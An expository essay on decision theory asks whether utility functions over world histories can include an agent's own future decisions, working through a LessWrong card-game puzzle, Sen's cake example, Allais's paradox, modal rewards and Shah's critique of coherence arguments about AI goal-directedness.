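# Whether a utility function over world histories can include one's own future decisions

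## Utility over world histories and the card game that raised the question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. On the standard account, expected utility theory, the agent gives a number to each way things could turn out. For each option, it multiplies these numbers by their probabilities under that option and adds up the results, then takes the option with the largest total. This assignment of numbers is the agent's utility function. Decision theorists disagree about what the numbers should attach to. The broadest choice is world histories, which are complete descriptions of how the world goes from start to finish, including what the agent does.

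Including the agent's own actions in the history creates a difficulty. The history includes choices the agent has not yet made, so the agent cannot evaluate its present options without some view of what it will do later, and that may depend on how it evaluates those options now. Philosophers, economists who study choice over time, and researchers who build formal models of artificial agents have all faced some version of this problem. It was unusually clear in a 2009 internet forum exchange about a card game with a deadly card in the deck.

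### The basic terms

A walker chooses in the morning between the valley path and the ridge. If she picks the ridge, she reaches a hut at noon, sees whether the weather is clear or stormy, and either goes on to the summit or turns back. She thinks there is a 70% chance of clear weather. Her utilities are as follows.

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Valley path | 5 |
| Ridge, clear weather, summit | 10 |
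| Ridge, clear weather, turns back | 4 |
| Ridge, storm, summit | 0 |
| Ridge, storm, turns back | 3 |

A complete history would also include what her cousin had for lunch, so each line of the table stands for an enormous number of histories that differ only in ways she does not care about. Grouping them is harmless as long as histories that differ in ways she does care about are on separate lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of somebody choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome because lemonade is better on a hot day, so the description has to include the weather.

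P(h | a) is the probability of history h if the agent takes option a, and u(h) is the utility of h. The expected utility of a is the sum of P(h | a) × u(h) over all histories. For the valley, this is 5. The ridge has no expected utility without probabilities for what the walker will do at the hut. If she goes on in clear weather and turns back in a storm, the ridge's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9. If she tends to lose her nerve and will turn back whatever the weather, it is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7, so the valley is better.

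A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet, including those that never arise. The walker has two first choices, two responses to clear weather at the hut, and two responses to a storm there, which makes eight policies. The four that start with the valley all lead to the same line of the table and the same utility of 5, but they are different policies because they differ in what she would do if she reached the hut.

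The numbers come from preferences between gambles. Suppose the walker is indifferent between the valley for certain and a lottery with even chances of her best history and her worst. If the best gets 10 and the worst gets 0, the valley must get 5. Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it must like C at least as much as A (transitivity). No outcome may be so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for a likely improvement (continuity). Whatever two lotteries have in common must not affect the choice between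 them (independence).

The theorem does not fix the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding 10 to every number in the table raises the valley from 5 to 15 and the clear-weather summit from 10 to 20, but the walker's choices stay the same. So "the summit is twice as good as the valley" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point, which matters a good deal when someone offers to double a person's utility.

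### Why histories and not moments

One could instead attach utility to moments, so that the agent gets some utility at each stage and a history is worth the sum of its stages. This is the popular approach in AI, especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Aggregating utility across time* that it has strange consequences when a choice affects how many stages there will be. Eleven stages worth 1 each add up to more than a single stage worth 10, so a long and barely tolerable life ranks above a short and happy one, although preferring the short one is surely not irrational. Worse, the ranking depends on where the zero point is set. If we subtract 2 from every stage, the long life is worth −11 and the short one 8, which reverses the ranking.

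Averaging over the stages solves the problem with the zero but creates others. Schwarz imagines a happy life of six stages worth 10 each. Adding one miserable stage worth −5 lowers the average to about 7.9, while adding three decent but unremarkable stages worth 3 each lowers it to about 7.7. The average therefore favours the miserable ending. Someone might have that preference, but rationality hardly requires it.

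Putting all the utility on the final result doesn't help either. A chess player wants to win, but she may also prefer some wins to others, such as one in which she surprises her opponent at move 38. Schwarz concludes that utility belongs to the entire sequence of stages, and he doesn't assume that it can be divided into contributions from each stage. A sequence's utility measures how much the agent prefers it to other sequences. Since preferences can change along the way, he adds that the ones relevant to the first choice are those the agent has when making it.

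A smaller case shows that a sum of daily rewards cannot represent every preference over histories. Somebody drinks tea or coffee on Monday and again on Tuesday, and cares only that the two drinks match. A utility function over histories can represent this preference by assigning 1 to tea–tea and coffee–coffee and 0 to the two mixed histories. Adding a reward for Monday's drink to a reward for Tuesday's cannot produce the same ranking, because tea–tea beats tea–coffee only if tea on Tuesday earns more than coffee on Tuesday, and coffee–coffee beats coffee–tea only if tea on Tuesday earns less.

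Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review the general results of this kind. Abel and colleagues had shown in 2021 that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones can't be reproduced by any reward that depends only on the latest state. Bowling and colleagues then identified the conditions under which rewards are enough. The preferences have to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, adding the same first step to two different histories may multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but may never reverse the difference. The tea drinker's preferences violate this condition, because Monday's drink determines which drink is preferred on Tuesday. One could repair the case by including what happened on Monday in Tuesday's state,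 but that amounts to attaching the reward to a history. Abel and Ho point out that rewards still have one large advantage, because they suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by breaking it into single steps, and a utility function over whole histories generally does not.

Other formal work also takes history into account. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences that can compare the same plan for the future after a traumatic history and after an elating one. In models of artificial agents, the history is usually a list of the agent's actions and observations. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), writes it as an alternating sequence (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) and uses a utility function that gives every finite sequence a number between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal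 Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical reward-maximising agent, and replace the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the interaction history. In both models, the agent's own actions make up half of the history that the utility function evaluates.

### The card game

Phil Goetz posed the game in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. He had just argued there that a society of agents who each maximise expected utility would keep accepting small risks of exterminating life until one of those risks came true, and he offered the game as a possible problem with that argument.

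Omega, a stock character in such puzzles who is immensely powerful and keeps its promises, offers the player an infinitely large deck of cards. If the player draws a star, Omega doubles their utility for the rest of their life. If they draw a skull, Omega kills them. After each star, the player may draw again. In Goetz's original deck, half the cards were stars and a tenth were skulls. The discussion soon moved to a simpler deck with 90% stars and 10% skulls.

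Doubling utility requires a zero point, and the usual convention puts death at 0 and the life the player would have had without Omega at 1. It is odd to give every death the same number, since dying just after winning the lottery is a great loss and dying while being tortured might be a relief. But a history that ends early does need some number. Wyeth and Hutter met the same problem because some of the hypotheses in their agent's beliefs predict only a finite stretch of history, which can be read as a chance of death. In one example, an agent can take a safe action that earns 1, or a perilous action that earns 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. That comparison depends on a history earning nothing more once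 it breaks off, and giving such histories a different number could reverse it.

If death has utility 0, the first draw has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, against 1 for walking away. A player who draws a star now has 2, and a second draw has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Every later draw is also worth 1.8 times what the player already has. But the chance of still being alive falls to about 35% after ten cards and to less than 0.2% after sixty. Goetz thought that anyone who maximises expected utility would keep drawing until dead, and suspected that this might count against maximising expected utility.

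The "utility" that Omega doubles might be the function whose expectation guides the player's choices, or it might be some measure of how good a history is, such as the player's well-being in it. A commenter who went by conchis suggested keeping the two apart and writing V for the measure of goodness. Doubling V need not double the function that guides choice, since a player may care less about each further doubling than about the one before. Whether the game has a best stopping point depends on how the two functions are related and on whether either has an upper bound.

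### DanArmak and outlawpoet

The part of the discussion that concerns one's own decisions took place between two commenters, DanArmak and outlawpoet, under a post called "Utilons vs. Hedons". (Utilons are units of what a person values, hedons units of what a person experiences.)

Outlawpoet asked why anyone would take even the first card. Doubling one's present utility did not seem worth a 10% chance of losing the whole future, particularly with more than two thirds of a life still to come. DanArmak answered that an expected-utility maximiser should draw the first card and every card after it, whatever the utility function contains, because the same reasoning applies to each. A third commenter, Douglas_Knight, pointed out that "current" utility made little sense, because decisions are meant to influence the future and utility therefore has to cover the whole future course of the world.

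Outlawpoet had by then realized that the offer concerned the expected utility of an entire life, and used this to argue against DanArmak. An entire life includes any later draws. A player who is going to keep drawing will be dead within minutes, so it is hard to see how that player has a 90% chance of a life twice as good. Omega would have to provide all the promised value in the time between draws.

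DanArmak replied that the player's possible futures include both playing again and not playing again. The player can decide to draw once and never again, but a second later Omega offers the deck again. The player remembers deciding to stop but is still free to draw, and the case for drawing is as good as before. DanArmak asked, "what place do decisions have in a utility function?" Perhaps the player could find a way to make the decision binding, but then why stop after one card rather than ten? Refusing to play at all also has a drawback, since it means turning down a single draw even when the chance of surviving it is 99.999%.

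Outlawpoet was not persuaded, and asked why a player should be barred from considering whether they would play again. On this view, expected utility already includes the decisions one is likely to make, so whether to draw depends on what Omega offers to double. If Omega doubles only the value of the life the player would have had by surviving the game, a player who expects to keep drawing would be foolish to draw even the first card. If Omega doubles total expected utility, including the effects of later draws, the player can happily draw until the end, and Omega will have to change the world drastically to keep its promise.

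Outlawpoet is right on the narrow point. The figure of 1.8 for the first card assumes that the player takes a life worth 2 and leaves the table. If the player never leaves, the same card with the same odds is worth 0, because the skull eventually turns up with probability 1 and death has a utility of 0.

But this does not answer DanArmak's worry. The player has to forecast the later draws in order to count them, and outlawpoet's forecast of drawing until death seems to depend on the argument that outlawpoet rejects. A player convinced by outlawpoet's reasoning would presumably stop at some point, which would make the forecast false.

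### Three questions about decisions

I think — no single answer could have settled the exchange, because the two commenters were partly answering different questions.

Outlawpoet argued that later choices matter through their effects. DanArmak asked what making a decision adds when the deck and the payoffs haven't changed. A further possibility, somewhere between the two, was that choosing might matter in itself.

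Later choices clearly matter through their effects. The walker's ridge is worth 7.9 or 3.7 depending on what she does at the hut, and the first card is worth 1.8 to a player who then stops and 0 to a player who never stops. Accounting for this requires only probabilities for the later choices, with no special term in the utility function. *Aggregating utility across time* places later choices among the "states", the features of the world that the present choice has to take as given, and recommends that an agent treat its future self as it would treat a different agent. The difficulty is in finding the probabilities. The walker might predict what she will do at the hut, as she would predict the weather, or she might treat it as something she can decide in the morning along with the route, and the two approaches can lead her to choose different routes.

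An agent may care about the act of choosing itself, apart from anything it brings about. Suppose two people each hold a lottery ticket and win nothing. One had turned down a certain $2,400 for a chance at a slightly larger prize, and the other was never offered a sure thing. Their bank balances are identical, but many people would rather be the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson in which the value of winning nothing depends partly on what would have happened had one chosen differently. A utility function over whole histories can represent such preferences, because the refusal is part of one history and absent from the other. But it is hard to decide which acts may carry a value of their own. If every act may, one can find a utility function to fit any behaviour, and it is no longer clear what calling somebody an expected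 utility maximiser rules out.

The status of an earlier resolve is harder still to settle. Suppose one player resolved to stop after one card, drew a star, and now faces the deck a second time, while another player is in the same position but never resolved anything. Some of the apparent difference between them belongs under the other two headings. If the resolve makes the first player less likely to go on drawing, it matters through its effects. If the first player would hate to go back on a decision, the history that contains the broken resolve gets a lower utility, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would treat anyone who values honouring past commitments.

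The hard case is a player who has no such feeling, faces no restraint, and calculates afresh that drawing another card is better. Defenders of resolute choice, such as the philosopher Edward McClennen, hold that an agent in suitable circumstances should carry out the plan it first judged best. Their critics reply that choosing against one's present preferences to follow a plan makes the idea of a preference meaningless. Even if a resolve to stop did have force, the player would still have to choose how many cards to draw first, which brings back DanArmak's question of why one and not ten. The arithmetic that favours one draw over none also favours a resolve to stop after ten over a resolve to stop after one.

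## Choosing what a history records

Suppose two players leave the card table with a life worth 2. One turned down another card, while the other wanted one but Omega had packed up the deck. Whether they have the same history depends on what a history records. If it records only what the players end up with, their histories are the same and must get the same utility. If it also records how they got there, the utilities may differ. World histories include what the agent does, which is a reason to record how the players got there, but much of decision theory lists only prizes or sums of money.

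### Sen's two kinds of outcome

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, named the two kinds of record. A culmination outcome is only the end result, while a comprehensive outcome also covers the process behind it, including the act of choosing. Sen gave two reasons why the act of choosing matters. People may care about the process, including who chooses. They may also have to choose before they have made up their minds, so the choice need not reveal a preference.

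His best-known example is about cake, and *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) uses it as a test case. A host passes round a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice, and a polite guest takes the medium one. On another day the plate holds only the small and medium slices, and she takes the small one. Her choices violate the contraction property, a standard consistency condition under which someone who picks an option from a set should still pick it after other options are removed. No assignment of numbers to the three slices can reproduce her behaviour, because medium would need a higher number than small on the first day and a lower one on the second.

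Utilities can represent the guest's choices if they are assigned to comprehensive outcomes. Suppose she values the slices at 1, 2 and 3 for their size, and subtracts 1.5 for taking the largest slice on the plate.

| Slice she takes | From a plate of three | From a plate of two |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Large | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | not on the plate |

She now maximises utility on both days. If the host puts the large slice in front of her, she gets the full 3 because she didn't grab it. A guest who reached for the same slice would get 1.5 only because she chose it herself.

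In some cases that look like this one, the history doesn't need to record the act of choosing. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance adds that there will also be cocaine. An extra option has again changed her choice between the original two, but here it does so by giving her evidence about the household. Suppose tea in an ordinary household is worth 10 to her, staying at home 5, and tea in a household with cocaine 0. If she is at first 90% confident that the household is ordinary, accepting is worth 9. After the offer, it is worth 0. The history has to record what sort of household she visits, but not which options she was offered. Baccelli and Mongin describe a model by Walter Bossert that handles the case in much this way, by treating "go and have tea" as an option with an uncertain result.

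### Gambling for fun and tossing for fairness

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that their axioms could not account for someone who enjoys gambling itself. They remarked that one could not state a "specific utility of gambling" at that level without contradiction.

Suppose a man likes a red scarf and a green scarf equally, and gives each a utility of 5. He also likes tossing coins, so he would rather toss a coin for the colour than simply take either scarf. But the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, the same as taking a scarf. An average of two equal numbers can't exceed them, so no utility function over scarves represents his preference.

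The difficulty disappears once the history includes the toss. He can assign a utility of 6 to either scarf won on a toss and 5 to either scarf taken from the shelf, so the toss is worth 6. The history would probably have to include the odds as well, since drawing from a bag with 99 red tokens and one green one gives little thrill. However, finding utilities from choices between gambles requires that each outcome can also be had for certain, and nobody can have "a red scarf won on a fair toss" for certain.

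In a story from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), a mother has a better reason to toss a coin. She has two children and one treat, which she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than just hand it to either. After the toss, the child who lost points out that a minute ago their mother preferred tossing to giving the treat to the winner, so she should toss again. She refuses because the child has already had a chance.

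If an outcome records only which child gets the treat, the mother's preferences are as impossible as the scarf lover's, and her refusal looks arbitrary because she has the same options after the toss as before it. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain such preferences by the value of the chances themselves. Half a chance of something may be worth more than half as much as the thing itself. Suppose a chance p of getting the treat is worth √p to a child, and the mother adds up the two children's values. Handing over the treat gives one child a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0, for a total of 1. A fair toss gives each a chance of 1/2, for a total of about 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41.

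Suppose she then tosses again because the first toss favoured her daughter, though she would have accepted a result in her son's favour. The daughter now needs to win twice, so her chance over the whole procedure is 1/4, and the son's is 3/4. The total falls to about 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37. If histories include each child's chances, the mother maximises expected utility both by tossing once and by refusing to toss again.

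Bradley and Stefánsson also allow a different response, which is to keep the shorter description of outcomes and give up the principle that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good however the coin lands. They also mention Ittay Nissan-Rozen's alternative explanation of the refusal, that the winner owns the treat once the coin has landed. The history would then need to record the toss and who won it, but no chances.

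### Broome's rule and its critics

The preferences of the guest, the scarf lover and the mother all become consistent once their histories include what they care about. But anybody's preferences could be made consistent this way. To limit this, the philosopher John Broome proposed in the early 1990s that two outcomes may be treated as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

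It is reasonable to care about manners, so under Broome's rule a medium slice that leaves a larger one for somebody else is a different outcome from a medium slice that doesn't. Suppose another man makes the same choices as the guest, but because he refuses to eat medium slices on Thursdays, and the second plate was offered on a Thursday. If caring about that is not reasonable, a medium slice on Thursday is the same outcome as a medium slice on any other day, and his preferences are inconsistent.

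The two people make identical choices and are distinguished by a judgement about which things are worth caring about. Many decision theorists think such judgements fall outside their subject. They take a person's ends as given and assess only whether the person pursues them coherently. Broome's rule depends on a substantive view of what matters, so anyone who uses it to defend expected utility has to defend that view too.

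Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" ambiguous. It could mean only that a preference fits with the person's other preferences and beliefs. In that sense, the guest's choices are coherent if we attribute to her a concern for politeness, and the man's are coherent if we attribute to him a dislike of Thursday slices. It could also mean that the preference is justified. We would then have to ask whether politeness suited the occasion, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution, before we could say whether the guest who took a slice of cake was consistent. They think most decision theory needs only the first, weaker sense.

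The philosopher James Dreier raises a separate objection: a reason that would make someone's choices coherent may not be the reason the person had. If the guest took the small slice because she lost track of what she wanted, her preferences really were inconsistent, and an observer who charitably cites politeness is wrong about her reason. This suggests a different rule, under which outcomes differ only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin favor this rule over the alternatives, although they doubt that one can always find out what the agent prefers. Asking the agent works for cake but less well for complicated gambles, where the proposed distinction may be the theorist's invention. When asking is impractical, they would use Broome's rule instead.

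Dreier's rule is more natural than Broome's for an agent writing down its own utility function, since the agent is trying to state what it cares about. Under Dreier's rule, the card player may distinguish "I stopped" from "Omega packed up the deck" just because the player cares about the difference. Broome's rule would first require an argument that it is reasonable to care about having stopped by one's own choice.

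### What redescription can rescue

Baccelli and Mongin's main complaint is that defenders of expected utility tend to redescribe an outcome or two, see the inconsistency disappear, and stop there. They would test a new description by working it out properly, with the existing tools of decision theory, and seeing whether it then explains the puzzling choices.

On the new description, the polite guest satisfies the contraction property, but only trivially. The medium slice is "the largest slice" on the plate of two and "the second largest" on the plate of three. Neither plate's options are now a subset of the other's, so the property does not constrain her choices across the two plates. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a repair on which the consistency condition helps to explain her choices.

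The harder case is a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Long shot at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Long shot at 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer Safe to Risky, and also to prefer the long shot at 500 to the long shot at 100. No utility function over money allows both. If 0, 100 and 500 million have utilities 0, 10 and 12, Safe is worth 10 and Risky 10.1. The second pair is the first with 100 replaced by 0 on balls 12 to 100, which lowers both options by 8.9, to 1.1 and 1.2. Whatever the utilities, this change lowers both options by the same amount, so it can't reverse the ranking. Leonard Savage's version of the theory includes this idea as an axiom,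 the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share should make no difference to the choice between them.

A popular repair is to count regret as part of the outcome. Someone who picks Risky and draws ball 11 gets nothing when they could have had 100 million for certain, whereas someone who draws ball 11 after picking the long shot at 500 would probably have got nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −20 instead of 0, Risky's expected utility falls to 9.9, which is below Safe's, and the long shot at 500 still has a higher expected utility than the long shot at 100.

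Baccelli and Mongin object that this puts regret in one cell of the table and ignores the rest. A person who picks Safe and draws ball 7 might also regret missing 500 million. Theories of regret usually measure it for each ball, as the gap between what the person got and what the other option would have paid. If we fill in the whole table this way, the gaps are the same for both pairs of options, so regret can't explain choosing differently in the two pairs.

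Disappointment does better at first, because it depends on how a result compares with what the same option would have paid on other balls. Risky pays 139 million on average and the long shot at 500 pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing after Risky. A theory of disappointment can therefore reproduce Allais's choices. But the value of a result on one ball then depends on the prizes on other balls, which the sure-thing principle was supposed to rule out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that one can keep the principle or account for the choices, but not both.

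Some people may also have Allais's preferences without any feeling that explains them. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes someone who has these preferences but cares only about money. Her preferences could fit expected utility theory only if the outcome included the gamble itself, as something she wants for its own sake.

The most successful repair Baccelli and Mongin discuss concerns an urn with one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg thought it reasonable to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both bets. The repair separates uncertainty about the contents of the urn from uncertainty about which ball is drawn, and applies expected utility to each. This explains the choices, but it gives up expected utility for the two kinds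 of uncertainty taken together. It also redescribes the possible states of the world and leaves the prizes unchanged, so it is little help to someone who hopes to solve every such problem with richer outcomes.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the theory. Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. By his account, Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this approach "utterly unpractical" for models of regret. Schwarz grants that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods and change the rule, and he finds it unfortunate that both projects are called decision theory. A utility function over world histories belongs to the first. Mongin and Baccelli give good reasons to doubt that regret explains Allais's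 choices, but their argument does not rule out including regret in a history.

### Choices made and choices that would have been made

Even a history that records everything that happens leaves out what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. The walker's four valley policies, for example, were all worth 5, although they differed in what she would have done at the hut.

If two policies give every history the same probability, they have the same expected utility under any utility function over histories.

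Suppose Omega lets the player draw one card and then always packs up the deck. A cautious player and a reckless player both take the card, but only the reckless one would accept a second. Both policies have the expected utility of a single draw, 1.8. Perhaps the cautious player values being someone who would have stopped if asked. No history could be given extra utility for that, because Omega never asks.

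Now suppose that after a star, Omega has probability q of offering one more card from the same kind of deck. The cautious player's policy is still worth 1.8. The reckless player's is worth 0.9 × [(1 − q) × 2 + q × 0.9 × 4] = 1.8 + 1.44q. If turning down a card adds 2 to the utility of a history, the cautious policy is worth 1.8 + 1.8q, which is 0.36q more than the reckless one. The cautious policy is therefore better even if Omega makes the offer only once in a million games. When q is 0, the two policies are worth the same, because the cautious player never has a card to turn down.

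One can avoid this by including the policy in the history. The utility function then takes two inputs, what happened and what the player would have done elsewhere. If leaving with a star is worth 2.5 to a cautious player and 2 to a reckless one, the cautious policy in the one-card game is worth 2.25 and the reckless policy 1.8. But then no two policies can lead to the same history. Even the walker's four valley policies would need separate utilities, although she takes the same path and has the same day in all of them.

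In Machina's example, the chances in the longer record already depend partly on what the mother would have done. Suppose the coin favours her daughter, who gets the treat. If the mother would have given it to her son had the coin landed the other way, each child had a chance of 1/2. If she would have tossed again in that case, the daughter had a chance of 3/4. The same things happen in the room either way, but on the numbers above the first history is worth 1.41 and the second 1.37.

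In a three-person variant, also from Bradley and Stefánsson, a decision-maker can either give something to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to whoever wins. After the toss, she may be tempted to give it to the first person after all and avoid the loss. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this would destroy the benefit of having had a chance. It certainly would if she were going to do it however the coin landed, because neither of the other two would ever have had a chance.

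Skalse and Abate (2024) study a related limit in reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because the tasks concern what is possible as well as what happens. An ordinary reward depends on the agent's state and action. A modal reward also depends on the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after every action in every state, including actions the agent never takes.

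They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. They also prove that no ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no real difference.

Suppose a robot can stay in a hall or enter a storeroom and remain there. It gets 1 point for reaching the storeroom and loses 2 for entering any place it can't leave. Staying in the hall earns 0. Entering earns 1 if the storeroom door opens from both sides, but −1 if the door locks behind the robot. In both buildings, a robot that enters goes through the same sequence of states and actions (hall, enter, storeroom, remain). A utility function over such sequences must give both the same number, so it ranks entering and staying incorrectly in one of the buildings. A designer who knows the building can avoid this by marking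 every room that has no way out by hand. Skalse and Abate think this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments nobody has mapped.

They are concerned with what the environment would have allowed, whereas the cautious player cares about what the player would have chosen. In both cases, though, the remedy is to add an input. Skalse and Abate give the reward function the transition function, and the cautious player could give the utility function the policy.

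The limit is strict if a history is a list of actions and observations, as it is for Hibbard and for Wyeth and Hutter. It is less clear for complete world histories. The lock on the storeroom door is part of the world, and so is a robot's program or whatever in a person's brain makes them cautious. If the two players differ in something like this, their complete histories differ too, even when Omega never offers a second card. A utility function could then favour the cautious player's kind of brain. But what that player would have done is still not an event in the history, and one has to work it out from the state of the brain and the laws that govern it.

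In the original card game, Omega offers another card after every star, so a player who would stop after one star and a player who would go on soon have different histories, and a record of the choices they made is enough to tell them apart. But that record is the same for two players who both stop after the first star, even if one would have taken an eleventh card after ten stars and the other would not.

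## Testing whether the utility function says anything

Utility functions over histories that record every choice can represent the polite guest's manners and the scarf lover's coin, but also any other pattern of choices. We may therefore learn nothing about a person from hearing that they maximise expected utility over world histories. Even a function that rules out most behaviour might also be of doubtful meaning, if no choice or other evidence could show whether some history should get a 3 or a 7.

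### Every policy maximises something

Let π be any deterministic policy, meaning one that prescribes exactly one action in each situation. Let u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent who follows π takes only the prescribed actions, however chance events turn out, so π has an expected utility of 1. No history has a utility above 1, so π maximises expected utility.

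The proof holds whatever π prescribes. Suppose a card player's policy is to draw until two stars have come up and then leave. If 90% of the cards are stars, three histories comply with this policy: the player draws a skull at once (probability 0.1), draws a star and then a skull (0.09), or draws two stars and leaves (0.81). These probabilities add up to 1. Other policies do worse under the same function.

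| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave after two stars | 1 |
| Never stop | 0.19 |
| Leave after one star | 0.10 |
| Never draw | 0 |

Never stopping scores 0.19 because a player who dies on one of the first two cards hasn't had a chance to disobey. Under this function, dying on the first card is exactly as good as leaving with a life worth 4.

The construction works because it assigns utility to the whole history. Suppose the player instead got one point for each prescribed action, and π prescribed drawing one card and then taking twenty harmless steps. Following π would earn 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 points on average, but skipping the card and taking the steps would earn 20.

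A policy that leaves some actions to chance needs a different function. An even simpler option is a constant function, which gives every history the same number, so every policy maximises it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses the constant function to show that anything can count as an agent if any utility function is allowed. Modelling something this way produces no false predictions, but it produces no informative ones either.

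The constant function permits all behaviour. The function built from π is as strict as a function could be, since it permits only behaviour that matches π, but the claim that some such function exists is empty. The function's defect is that one has to know the policy before writing the function down, so a player who is wondering whether to draw a second card can't use it to decide.

### Shah's objection and the replies

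In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this result to criticise an argument about advanced AI, which runs roughly as follows. An agent that violates the conditions of expected utility theory will sometimes give up something it values for nothing. A very capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would behave as an expected utility maximiser and therefore pursue goals in ways that could be dangerous.

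Shah objected to the last step. A creature that merely twitches, an example discussed in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also maximises the expectation of some utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds the example of an "agent" that does nothing. Shah still thought there were plausible reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals, but that those reasons had to come from outside the mathematics of expected utility.

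Whether someone's choices can conflict with every utility function depends on how much of the history the function takes into account. Suppose a collector pays a penny to swap a red stamp for a blue one, another to swap the blue for a green, and a third to get the red one back. If her utility depends only on her stamp and her money, and she likes money, no function fits her choices, because she ends up with the same stamp and three pennies fewer. If her utility depends on the whole history, a function can fit, because having the red stamp after three trades is a different outcome from having kept it all along, and she may prefer the history with the trades.

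One reply to Shah is that a utility function makes predictions once its values are fixed. Suppose a player is indifferent between walking away and drawing a card from a deck in which 60% of the cards are stars and the rest mean death. If death has utility 0 and a star has utility 1, walking away must have utility 0.6. The player should then refuse a deck with 55% stars and accept one with 65%. The player should also prefer a coin flip between a star and walking away, which has utility 0.8, to a deck with 75% stars. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) argues that the interesting part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that one number per outcome determines the agent's preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

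But the player's first choice helps us predict the others only because the same three outcomes recur. If "walked away from a 60% deck" and "walked away from a 55% deck" are different outcomes with unrelated utilities, we can't use the first choice to predict the second. Fixing the utilities in advance lets us predict the choices again only if somebody has also decided which differences between histories don't matter.

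Another reply appeals to usefulness. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that every object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to what it actually brings about and 0 to everything else. But Fernandez adds that if it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model. Modelling the twitching creature this way isn't useful, because one has to list the twitches before writing the function.

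A preference for simple functions also helps. Suppose an agent faces ten yes-or-no situations, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. If we allow only four utility functions, each with a single best policy, at least 1,020 of the policies maximise none of them. However, some aimless policies, such as "always twitch", are simple too, and the function that rewards constant twitching is nearly as simple.

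Restricting the form of the utility function can make it rule out more choices. Suppose the card player's utility must be Vᵃ, where V is the value of the player's life and a is some positive number. Another star multiplies this utility by 2ᵃ, so one more draw multiplies expected utility by 0.9 × 2ᵃ, however many stars the player has. Every draw therefore raises expected utility if a is above about 0.152 and lowers it if a is below that. Except in the borderline case, nobody with such a function takes the first card and turns down the second, so a player who does this must have a different utility function.

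Schwarz would not defend the general theory against the charge of emptiness. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he writes that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory and that "this is as it should be", because one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. He also rejects limits such as Broome's rule. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two things, but somebody prefers one and pays to get it. Schwarz thinks she is doing what she should given her desire, and any fault is in the desire. He leaves restrictions on utility to economists, who want to derive laws of demand.

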